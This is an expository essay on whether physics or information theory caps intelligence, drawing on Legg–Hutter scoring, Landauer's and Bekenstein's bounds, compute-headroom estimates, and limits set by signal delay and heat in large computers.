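# Could physical or informational laws cap intelligence?

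## What would it mean for intelligence to have a cap?

For machines, the relevant sense of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. A cap would be a level of that ability that no system of any design could exceed. Possible sources of a cap include the physics of computation, the amount of information a system can gather, theorems of logic, and a loss of coherence in very capable systems. The question gained importance in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". If a cap exists, such an explosion would have to stop at or below it.

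A paradigm limit is weaker, because it holds for only one kind of hardware or algorithm, and engineers can get past it by switching to another. Aviation has examples of both kinds of limit. Propeller aircraft lose efficiency near the speed of sound, and jet engines got past that barrier, but no aircraft of any design will outrun light. Light travels at 300 million metres per second and an airliner cruises at about 250, so the headroom, meaning the distance between what exists now and the limit, is a factor of roughly a million, or six orders of magnitude. The speed of light is a real cap on aircraft, but it plays no part in their design. Anyone who claims that intelligence has a cap therefore has to argue that the limit is real and also estimate how high it is.

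### A score with a maximum

Neither task makes sense without some way to say that one system is more intelligent than another. The best-known formal proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return, with the rewards scaled so that the total in any one environment never exceeds 1. An agent's score, written Υ (upsilon), combines its results across every environment that a computer could simulate:

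Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, with simple environments given more weight than complicated ones. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and can do nothing in the rest.

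The weights follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend this with a familiar test question. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights would rank agents differently, but the weighted sum of rewards would still have an upper bound as long as the weights add up to a finite total, because the rewards never exceed 1.

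Intelligence has a maximum on the Legg–Hutter score simply because of the way the score adds up bounded rewards. The agent that reaches this maximum is AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run exactly. Nobody can use the score to tell how far below the maximum humans are. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

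Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses board games to show how little we learn from knowing that a maximum exists. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, a program could learn optimal strategies by playing against itself, and after that more computing power would not improve its play. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter treats that search as infeasible in practice (he allows that the matter in the universe might suffice for chess, though probably not for Go), so players can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. When Kasparov was champion, knowing that perfect play existed did not tell anyone how far below it he was. We now know the gap was large because engines beat every human by a wide margin and still do not play perfectly.

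Hutter leaves open where humans stand on the general scale. He notes that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us. He doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

### What the ceiling is a ceiling on

A cap on intelligence can mean different things. One is a ceiling on intelligence itself, reached when no better decision exists given what the system knows, as in tic-tac-toe. Another is a ceiling on how much skill a given amount of computing power, energy or data can support, as in chess, where more of these resources raises the ceiling. A third is a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, even with flawless decisions. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen will lose to a good club player who plays soundly, and an experiment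 on a living organism takes as long as the organism takes to grow.

A physical bound on computation per joule limits how much computation a system can do with a given amount of energy. Deriving a cap on intelligence from this bound also requires claims about how much energy a system could ever obtain and how much each additional computation would increase its intelligence.

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. FLOP counts miss improvements in software, so forecasters use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), breaks the recent growth of effective compute into three factors. Computation per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic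 efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year, while warning that each factor is uncertain. At that pace, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, and a limit at a million times the level of today's systems would be six years away. However, effective compute is an input, and the report leaves open whether capability rises in proportion to it or far more slowly.

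### Limits on level and limits on speed

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts the places where a self-improving AI might level off into six kinds.

| Ceiling | What would set it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments, can lose unbalanced games, and may face chaotic systems that it cannot predict |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best hardware and algorithms still run on finite matter and energy; the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
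| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power |
| Training data | Available data say little about some domains, especially knowledge that people do not put into words |
| Earlier limits | Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before any of the above |

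Only the top entry is a cap in the strict sense, and even there Ord mixes limits on reasoning with limits on what reasoning can accomplish. New chips, algorithms, data or a better starting system would raise the last four limits. The ceiling per unit of resource is an intermediate case. No design can exceed it, but a system can still improve by gathering more resources, at a rate that interstellar distances eventually limit. Ord objects that much of the literature tacitly assumes a self-improving system will reach the top limit. It might stop well below, and different systems might then stop at different levels.

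He also distinguishes a limit on the level a system reaches from a limit on how fast it gets there. The main candidate for a speed limit is a minimum generation time, his term for how long one round of improvement takes. Designing a new chip-making process can take decades and training a better model takes months, and probably no amount of intelligence could remove all of that delay.

A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the difference. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unchanged and take 46.5 months in total. Each later one takes a month, so the sixth comes at 47.5 months,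 and computers end year four 64 times faster than they started. A year later their speed has doubled 18 times, for a factor of about 260,000. The minimum doubling time prevents infinite speed in finite time, but it does not cap the speed computers can eventually reach. Real hardware would hit physical limits at some point, but that is a separate constraint, and an argument for one does not support the other.

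### How the choice of measure creates or removes a ceiling

Ord also warns that an apparent cap can depend on the scale used to measure progress. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in ten tasks on average, one at 99% fails once in a hundred, and one at 99.9% fails once in a thousand. On the percentage scale, the last step is a gain of less than one point, and progress is close to its limit of 100%. Engineers often prefer to measure the mean time between failures, which increases tenfold in the same step and has no upper limit. It becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

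The same caution applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI published by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of computer work METR tests, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

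The Elo scale used for chess ratings is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If an engine gains 100 points every year, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. But if either number grows without bound, so does the other. Switching between rating and odds therefore changes how fast progress looks but cannot create a ceiling, whereas switching between reliability and time between failures can.

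Hutter applies the second kind of switch to intelligence. If perfect play scores I = 1, the transformed score 1/(1 − I) is 10, 100 and 1,000 when I is 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and it goes to infinity as I approaches 1. He finds the original scale more natural, since a gain of 0.001 near the top seems small. But he also suggests that a tiny lead might decide which very advanced agents survive, much as split seconds decide a race. Choosing between these readings requires evidence about how much a difference in score changes the outcome of a contest or the success of a plan, which mathematics alone can't provide. A flattening curve on a test that stops at 100% is therefore weak evidence of a cap.

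### Walsh's argument and two replies

The computer scientist Toby Walsh states the case for a cap most directly, in the "limits of intelligence" argument of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He notes that any thinking machine must obey the universe's fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and the impossibility of knowing a particle's position and momentum exactly. Complex systems also have limits that no one derives from basic physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on the correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that humans can sustain 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh argues that intelligence, also a complex phenomenon, may have limits of this kind. He sees no reason to think either that humans are near such a limit or that it lies far above us.

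Walsh's argument is more modest than its reputation. He expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, and he was arguing against runaway exponential growth. He concedes that physical limits probably leave electronic machines much more room than brains, so his argument rests mostly on the analogy with Dunbar's number. The analogy fits poorly, because a correlation with brain size implies that the limit rises as brains get bigger. That limit looks like a paradigm limit in the terms used above.

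Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees that limits exist and had catalogued many of them himself. He gives the example of checkers, which computer scientists have solved completely, so no further improvement is possible. But he argues that the limits on intelligence in general may be so remote that no system would reach them in practice. He also answers Walsh's related argument about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each generation of AI adds half as much intelligence as the one before, the total never exceeds double its starting value. Yampolskiy accepts this but replies that other series of shrinking gains have no upper bound on their total. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number. That series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so his example shows that growth could be unbounded but not that it would be fast. Their papers' titles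 suggest more disagreement than there is about the cap itself, since both accept that one exists and neither estimates its height.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) parodies scepticism about machine intelligence by giving at least seven arguments that machines can never become larger than humans. Replacing intelligence with size in this way is also a useful test of real arguments. If an argument for a cap on intelligence would also rule out ships and cranes, it must be flawed. Any serious case for a low cap therefore needs a premise that is true of intelligence but false of size.

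The parody does not show that caps are absurd. Size has a cap, enormously far above the human body, because a large enough heap of matter collapses under its own gravity. The parody also does not refute Walsh, who claims only that a limit might be near. We can look at a ship and see that the limit on size is not near. We have had less evidence of this kind for general intelligence, although engineers have already built machines that surpass humans in single domains such as chess.

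### Why the height matters

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require only systems that can outplan and outmanoeuvre human institutions, not unlimited intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, lists first among its key points that "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." The essay *AGI Ruin* accepts that theoretical upper bounds exist, for example that one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the probability spread over competing hypotheses, but says they "seem very high". A cap several orders of magnitude above the best human minds would not affect the argument for catastrophe. A cap only slightly above them would seriously weaken it, but some danger would remain, because AI systems could still run faster and in more copies even if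 the quality of each one's decisions were limited. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely for that reason, at least when one counts the intelligence of whole collectives of AI systems.

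## How much computation does physics allow?

Physics is a natural place to look for a cap on intelligence, because no design can get around a law of nature. Physicists have derived a minimum for the energy a computer must use, and maximums for the number of steps it can take per second and the amount of information it can hold.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

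E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for about 3.5×10²⁰ erasures, and wiping a terabyte of memory costs at least 23 billionths of a joule.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible starting states end up as one. The underlying laws of motion never merge states like this. Given the final arrangement of every particle, one could in principle run the laws backwards and recover the starting arrangement. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive outside the memory, in the random motion of nearby molecules, where nobody can read it. This increases the entropy of the surroundings, which shows up as heat.

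The physicist Seth Lloyd writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that John von Neumann had earlier guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. Landauer showed that only some must. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output reveals its input and it need not dissipate any energy. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information and must dissipate energy.

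The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so it is 71 times lower for a computer at 4.2 K than for one at 300 K. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even an ideal refrigerator that moves the heat to room-temperature surroundings raises the total energy required by the same factor of 71. Only colder surroundings, such as deep space, lower the total.

### Laboratory tests of Landauer's bound

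In the newest experiment, *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) cooled a strip of superconducting niobium to 4.2 K and studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current that can store a bit by resting in one of two neighbouring spots. They rocked the vortex with an alternating current and calculated the energy lost per cycle from the part of its motion that lagged behind the driving current. In their simulations, the energy needed to erase a bit was within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit.

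TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* gives the team's estimate as about five times the bound and lists several reservations. The team never actually erased a bit, because a steady back-and-forth drive cannot do so. One of the three peer reviewers opposed the final version, objecting that the team had inferred the work rather than measured it. The most efficient vortices also hop between their two positions thousands of times a second on their own, so they hold a bit for less than a millisecond.

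An experiment at room temperature gives firmer evidence. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in a cantilever, a microscopic springboard whose tip sits on one side or the other of a midpoint. The group had already shown that very slow erasure of this device reaches Landauer's bound, with an uncertainty of 1%. The new work measures the price of speed. For a simple erasure procedure lasting n of the cantilever's natural vibrations, the average work is close to

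W = kT (ln 2 + 4.2/n)

provided n is well above 2. An erasure over ten vibrations takes about 9 milliseconds and costs 1.11 kT, which is 60% above the bound. At higher speeds the cantilever has no time to shed its heat, and the simple procedure becomes both expensive and unreliable. A procedure that the group found by machine learning needs only a quarter of the work when the erasure lasts a single vibration.

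Older tests used different systems. SciTechDaily's *The Quantum Price of Forgetting* (2025) describes one in which physicists at the Vienna University of Technology measured the energy and entropy that pass into the surroundings when a cloud of atoms loses information. The first verification, in 2012, used a microscopic particle that a laser held in one of two wells. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that the average heat approached kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower.

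*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that erasing an asymmetric bit, whose two states are not equivalent, can take less work than kT ln 2. However, writing the bit takes extra work that cancels the saving, so the bound still holds.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run this way. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Because the gate preserves those two bits, the machine can run the step backwards. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results until it has the answer, copies the answer out, and then runs the whole computation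 in reverse, which returns its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

Reversible computing still has drawbacks. Leftover intermediate results take up memory, running the computation backward takes time, and physical circuits lose more energy the faster they run. Noise also causes errors, and Lloyd points out that a computer has to expel each corrected error into its surroundings, which dissipates kT ln 2 of energy. Still, engineers had built reversible electronic circuits by the time he wrote, and these dissipated considerably less energy than conventional ones. Landauer's bound on erasure holds for any design, but as a limit on computation it is a paradigm limit, because it applies only to irreversible logic, as in today's chips.

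### A limit on steps per second

Even a computer that wasted no energy would face a limit on speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move into a state that is perfectly distinguishable from its present one. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit requires such a move, so if every operation does, a computer can perform at most

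2E/πħ operations per second.

Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy, by E = mc², is 9×10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. Parallel processing does not change the total, since dividing the energy among more gates slows each one in proportion.

Hans Bremermann reached a similar number in 1962 by dividing energy by Planck's constant, which gives about 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Critics said he misread the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the later theorem is a better basis for the figure.

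The ultimate laptop is impractical because, to use all its energy, it would have to convert its entire mass into radiation at about 590 million kelvins. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, expelling the errors would take about 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, since it has about 10²⁵ nuclei and each could perform 10¹⁵.

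Energy limits machines that erase information as they compute long before the physical limit on speed does. At room temperature, the Sun's entire output could power about 1.3×10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second, about 1/4,000 of the operations per second that Lloyd's formula allows for one kilogram of matter.

### Does every operation need a new state?

The speed limit assumes that each operation takes the computer to a new distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a counterexample, a quantum computer with a clock that keeps track of which gate comes next. The clock starts in a broad superposition of many readings, and this superposition moves along the sequence of gates. After any one gate, it still overlaps almost entirely with its previous position, so the computer's new state is barely distinguishable from the last. The computer still eventually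 applies every gate.

Jordan adds idle steps before and after the real gates so that the wave can start before the first gate and finish after the last. The whole run then passes through about three distinguishable states, however many gates the program has. The number of gates per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to the program's length, without limit. In one worked example, someone who reads the clock at the end finds the computation finished at least 88% of the time.

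Jordan does not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. If the forces between the parts keep their ordinary strength, the ratio of speed to energy grows without limit but the speed does not. The basic design also needs roughly one extra quantum bit for every gate, and nobody has shown that it can tolerate noise. Assuming a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed restores a limit on speed. If bits sit an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres) and signals travel at the speed of light, a gate between neighbouring bits takes at least 3×10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A kilogram with 10²⁵ atoms could then perform around 10⁴³ such gates a second. So there is still a limit on speed despite Jordan's objection, but its value depends on assumptions about matter and space as well as energy.

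### A limit on memory

In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound on the information that a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, mass included, the number of bits is at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. His argument was that if an object could hold more than this, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The formula is for systems whose own gravity is weak. No choice of hardware gets round it, although a larger or heavier computer has a larger allowance.

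The Bekenstein bound limits the information in one kilogram of matter within a one-litre sphere to 1.6×10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated that radiation with the same energy in the same volume could store 2.1×10³¹ bits, about 75 billion times less. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6×10¹³ bits, about 18 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's estimate.

### Turning the bounds into headroom

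Most of these limits describe machines that nobody knows how to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make the most direct attempt to estimate AI's headroom from physical limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They measure headroom in effective compute and set aside regulation and other human constraints.

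| Source of growth | Headroom (orders of magnitude) | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | Efficiency of human learning, and how far algorithms might surpass it |
| Chip technology | about 6 | Landauer's bound, without reversible computing |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | Solar power that reaches the Earth |
| Chip production in space | a further 9 | The whole output of the Sun |

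In total, effective compute could grow by 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 33 with all of the Sun's energy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold each year. If that pace could continue, it would reach the smaller limit in 24 years.

The chip estimate uses Landauer's bound. Davidson and colleagues start from 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule and convert erasures into FLOPs. An operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round the total to 10 bits, which gives a ceiling of 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J. They put present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch that the current hardware paradigm allows only a 200-fold improvement, or about two of those orders of magnitude. If energy efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, the pace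 that Genewein and colleagues give for computation per dollar, chips would reach that 200-fold improvement in about 13 years.

The software figure is larger and less certain. Davidson and colleagues put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. In February 2025, they assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If an operation is equally useful in both cases, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, leaving five orders of magnitude to gain. They add another 4 to 12 because the brain is itself far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within the constraints of biology. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle. This range is a judgement about how good algorithms can get, not a calculation from physical law, and its low and high ends differ by a factor of 100 million.

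For chip production, the note estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's whole output would multiply the supply by roughly another billion.

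### Checking the chip estimate against 2026 hardware

Hardware figures from 2026 suggest a lower starting point than the note's 10¹³ FLOP/J. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a preprint, uses 10¹² FLOP/J as its reference value and gives a range of 10¹² to 10¹³ for large-scale use of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Starting from 10¹² raises the headroom from 6.5 to 7.5 orders of magnitude. According to the preprint, Rubin chips do not always perform more operations per joule than their Blackwell predecessors, because power draw rose from about 1 kilowatt to about 2.

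*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that chips now save a great deal of energy by calculating with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit operation discards about half as many bits as an 8-bit one, which roughly doubles the physical limit on FLOP/J, but each operation also accomplishes less.

The assumption of ten erasures per operation is more doubtful. It counts the input bits that do not come out, but almost none of the bits produced in between. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers first produces 64 intermediate bits, one for each pair of digits, which the chip later overwrites. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to handle most of its intermediate bits reversibly. The note's limit for non-reversible computing therefore assumes a good deal of reversible computing.

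If each operation erases 1,000 bits instead, the ceiling falls to 3.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/J and the headroom to between 4.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that each switching event in a single logic gate uses 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's minimum energy. Six orders of magnitude is therefore a defensible but probably optimistic figure for the headroom of irreversible chips.

### The brain as a comparison

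The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the 10²⁴ operations of lifetime learning are spread over 30 years, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 5×10¹³ per joule, which is 5 to 50 times as efficient as the chips of 2026. A one-kilowatt chip that achieves 10¹² FLOP/J would match the brain's speed at 50 times the power. The comparison is loose, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic and estimates of the equivalent rate differ by several orders of magnitude.

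Even a rough comparison with the brain shows that physics does not limit thinking machines to near the human level. If each operation required ten erasures, Landauer's bound would allow a 20-watt computer to perform about 700,000 times as many operations as the brain. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the factor would be 7,000. If the brain's true rate were also 100 times higher than estimated, the factor would still be 70, and a machine could use more than 20 watts.

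### From bounded computation to bounded intelligence

If greater intelligence eventually requires more computation, whatever the algorithm, then these bounds also cap intelligence. The height of that cap depends on how much intelligence additional computation adds, which thermodynamics does not determine.

Exhaustive search gains little from extra computation. A planner that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so 10²⁴ times as much computation would let it handle only 80 more choices. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at full speed for a year, could try every combination of 193 choices. For problems that allow no better method, physics therefore sets a fairly low limit. But people and AI systems seldom search exhaustively. Chess engines became far better than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play.

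Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in effective compute raises capability by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) are about six orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, roughly four from extra training computation and two from better algorithms. Headroom of 24 orders would then allow four more gains as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The gains might well shrink, however. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate performance to compute, have predicted progress well over limited ranges but eventually level off, and sometimes fail altogether. Deriving a low cap from physics would require showing that returns fall steeply for every possible design, which no bound on energy, speed or memory implies.

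Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to supply the missing link by tying intelligence to energy directly. He scores a system on a finite list of tasks, a simplified version of the Legg–Hutter score, and assumes that

I ≤ αN

where I is the score, N is the number of irreversible operations and α is the most intelligence that one such operation can yield. Since each irreversible operation costs at least kT ln 2, a system that works for a time τ must satisfy

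P/I ≥ kT ln 2 / (ατ)

where P is its power. Real hardware multiplies the right-hand side by an overhead factor. To see the scale, suppose that a human-level score takes 10¹⁶ erasures a second, which is what ten erasures for each of the brain's estimated operations would imply. The minimum power is then 29 millionths of a watt.

The result sets the minimum energy needed for a given level of intelligence, and a system that uses more energy may score higher. That minimum also depends on α, which Perrier does not estimate and which better algorithms would raise. He links intelligence to irreversible operations because planning involves merging imagined futures and overwriting memories. Computers usually do plan this way, but Bennett's result means that they could run the same plans reversibly. An agent with finite memory must eventually forget something, but this does not determine how much it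 must forget for each unit of intelligence. Perrier lists the assumed link as a limitation and says it is unclear how generally it holds. Another theorem in the paper caps intelligence per watt in terms of how a system's internal state changes, but the two sides of its formula have different units, so it cannot yield a numerical limit as it stands.

Later work refines the accounting but does not close this gap. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) uses separate overhead factors for the hardware that trains a system and the hardware that runs it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) replaces the single score with two per-joule measures, one for learning and one for control. It derives its benchmark for a closed cycle, because otherwise a system could appear more efficient than it is by leaving some of its energy use uncounted.

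*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compares chips running the same language models and finds that Nvidia's B200 delivers 1.6 to 2.3 times as much "intelligence per joule" as Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip, while SambaNova's SN40L, a data-centre chip, delivers 6.5 to 7.4 times as much. Switching between existing chips can therefore improve efficiency about sevenfold, but present logic gates use thousands to millions of times more energy than the Landauer floor.

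## Does concentrating computation in one place eventually stop helping?

The bounds on energy, speed and memory limit how many operations a machine can perform, regardless of where in the machine they happen. A machine that thinks as a single system must also combine the results. If its parts are far apart, signal delays leave them idle much of the time. Packing them tightly shortens the delays but traps heat, and enough mass in a small enough space collapses under its own gravity. Because of these tradeoffs, adding hardware in one place might eventually stop making a system more capable.

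### How far apart the parts can be

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres in a second. If all the parts of a system must exchange signals f times a second, a signal has to cross the whole system within 1/f seconds. The system can then be at most

D = c/f

across, where c is the speed of light. At 1 GHz, or a billion exchanges a second, the limit is 30 centimetres. At 10 Hz it is 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. If each part has to send a request and receive the answer within the same cycle, both limits halve.

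Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimates that a humanlike mind in software, running at human speed, could extend for 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. This is because a human mind acts as a whole roughly ten times a second, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Our brains are limited to a much smaller size because nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres a second. A nerve signal takes a millisecond to cover 10 centimetres, and light covers 300 kilometres in that time.

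Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio, S, which counts how many operating cycles go by while a signal crosses the system:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

S is about 1 for a human brain and was between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999. It rises as a system gets larger or its parts get faster. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours, and acted as a whole just as often in its own subjective time, could be at most 30 metres across.

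A high S does not rule out a large mind. Sandberg points out that the brain already works in layers. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. He conjectures that a much larger mind could use more layers, with fast local parts doing most of the processing and the highest level making decisions slowly. If so, c/f limits the size of any part that must work in step at rate f, but not the size of the whole mind.

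### Which work can proceed in parallel

How much delay matters depends on the task. Some tasks divide into independent parts, such as searching a library for a phrase or testing thousands of molecules against the same target. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. A weather simulation has to compute Tuesday's weather before Wednesday's, although different computers can handle different regions for Tuesday.

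Amdahl's law gives the most that extra processors can achieve. If a fraction s of the work must run in sequence, N processors finish the job faster than a single processor by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a research project takes one computer 100 hours, with 95 hours spent on independent tests of candidate drugs and 5 on a chain of reasoning about what to test and what the results mean. With 95 computers, the project takes 6 hours. With a million, it takes 5 hours and a third of a second, and no number of computers can bring it below 5 hours. Going lower requires faster individual processors or a method with fewer sequential steps.

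Amdahl's law limits how quickly a system finishes a given task, which is different from how well it can do the task. The million computers could instead work for the full 100 hours and test a million times as many drugs. They might find a much better drug or only a slightly better one, depending on how rare good candidates are.

### Getting the heat out

A compact machine has short delays but little surface through which to lose heat. Suppose a spherical computer produces p watts in every cubic metre and sheds q watts through every square metre of surface. It stays at a steady temperature only if

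p × (4/3)πR³ ≤ q × 4πR²

and therefore

R ≤ 3q/p

Doubling the radius produces eight times as much heat but only four times as much surface.

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg works out what this means for a computer that cools only by radiating heat into space. Ordinary matter melts above roughly 3,600 K, and at that temperature a surface radiates 9.5 million watts per square metre. A computer that produced heat as densely as a modern processor, at about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. One that produced heat as densely as a human brain could reach 2 kilometres. But no present chip survives such temperatures. At 300 K the surface radiates about 20,000 times less heat, so the maximum radius shrinks to 0.014 millimetres at the processor's heat density and about 10 centimetres at the brain's.

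Pumping a coolant through the interior relaxes the limit. The coolant removes heat faster than the bare surface could radiate it, and can carry it to radiators much larger than the computer. But the pipes take up space, and those that cool the centre have to pass through the outer layers. Beyond a certain size, the volume left for computing grows only with the square of the radius. A larger machine still performs more operations in total, but pipes fill a growing share of it and push the computing parts further apart.

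The blog post's example uses quantum-dot circuits, an experimental type of logic projected to produce about 62,000 watts per cubic metre. It assumes that each square metre of pipe cross-section can carry away 100,000 watts. In a sphere with a radius of 1 kilometre, the formula leaves only 0.5% of the volume for computing (the post gives 0.1%, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Running the circuits at 3% of full speed would cut their heat a thousandfold and let computing parts fill 86% of the sphere. Each part would be about 30 times slower, but the whole sphere would perform five to six times as many operations per second.

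Heat therefore forces a choice between speed and total output. A machine that runs long chains of sequential steps should be small and fast, and will run hot, while one built for parallel work can do more in total if it is large, cool and slow.

### Compression and gravity

Gravity first limits how large a solid structure can be. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere could reach a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's, before the pressure at its centre broke the chemical bonds. A structure with half the density could be twice as wide and contain four times as much mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

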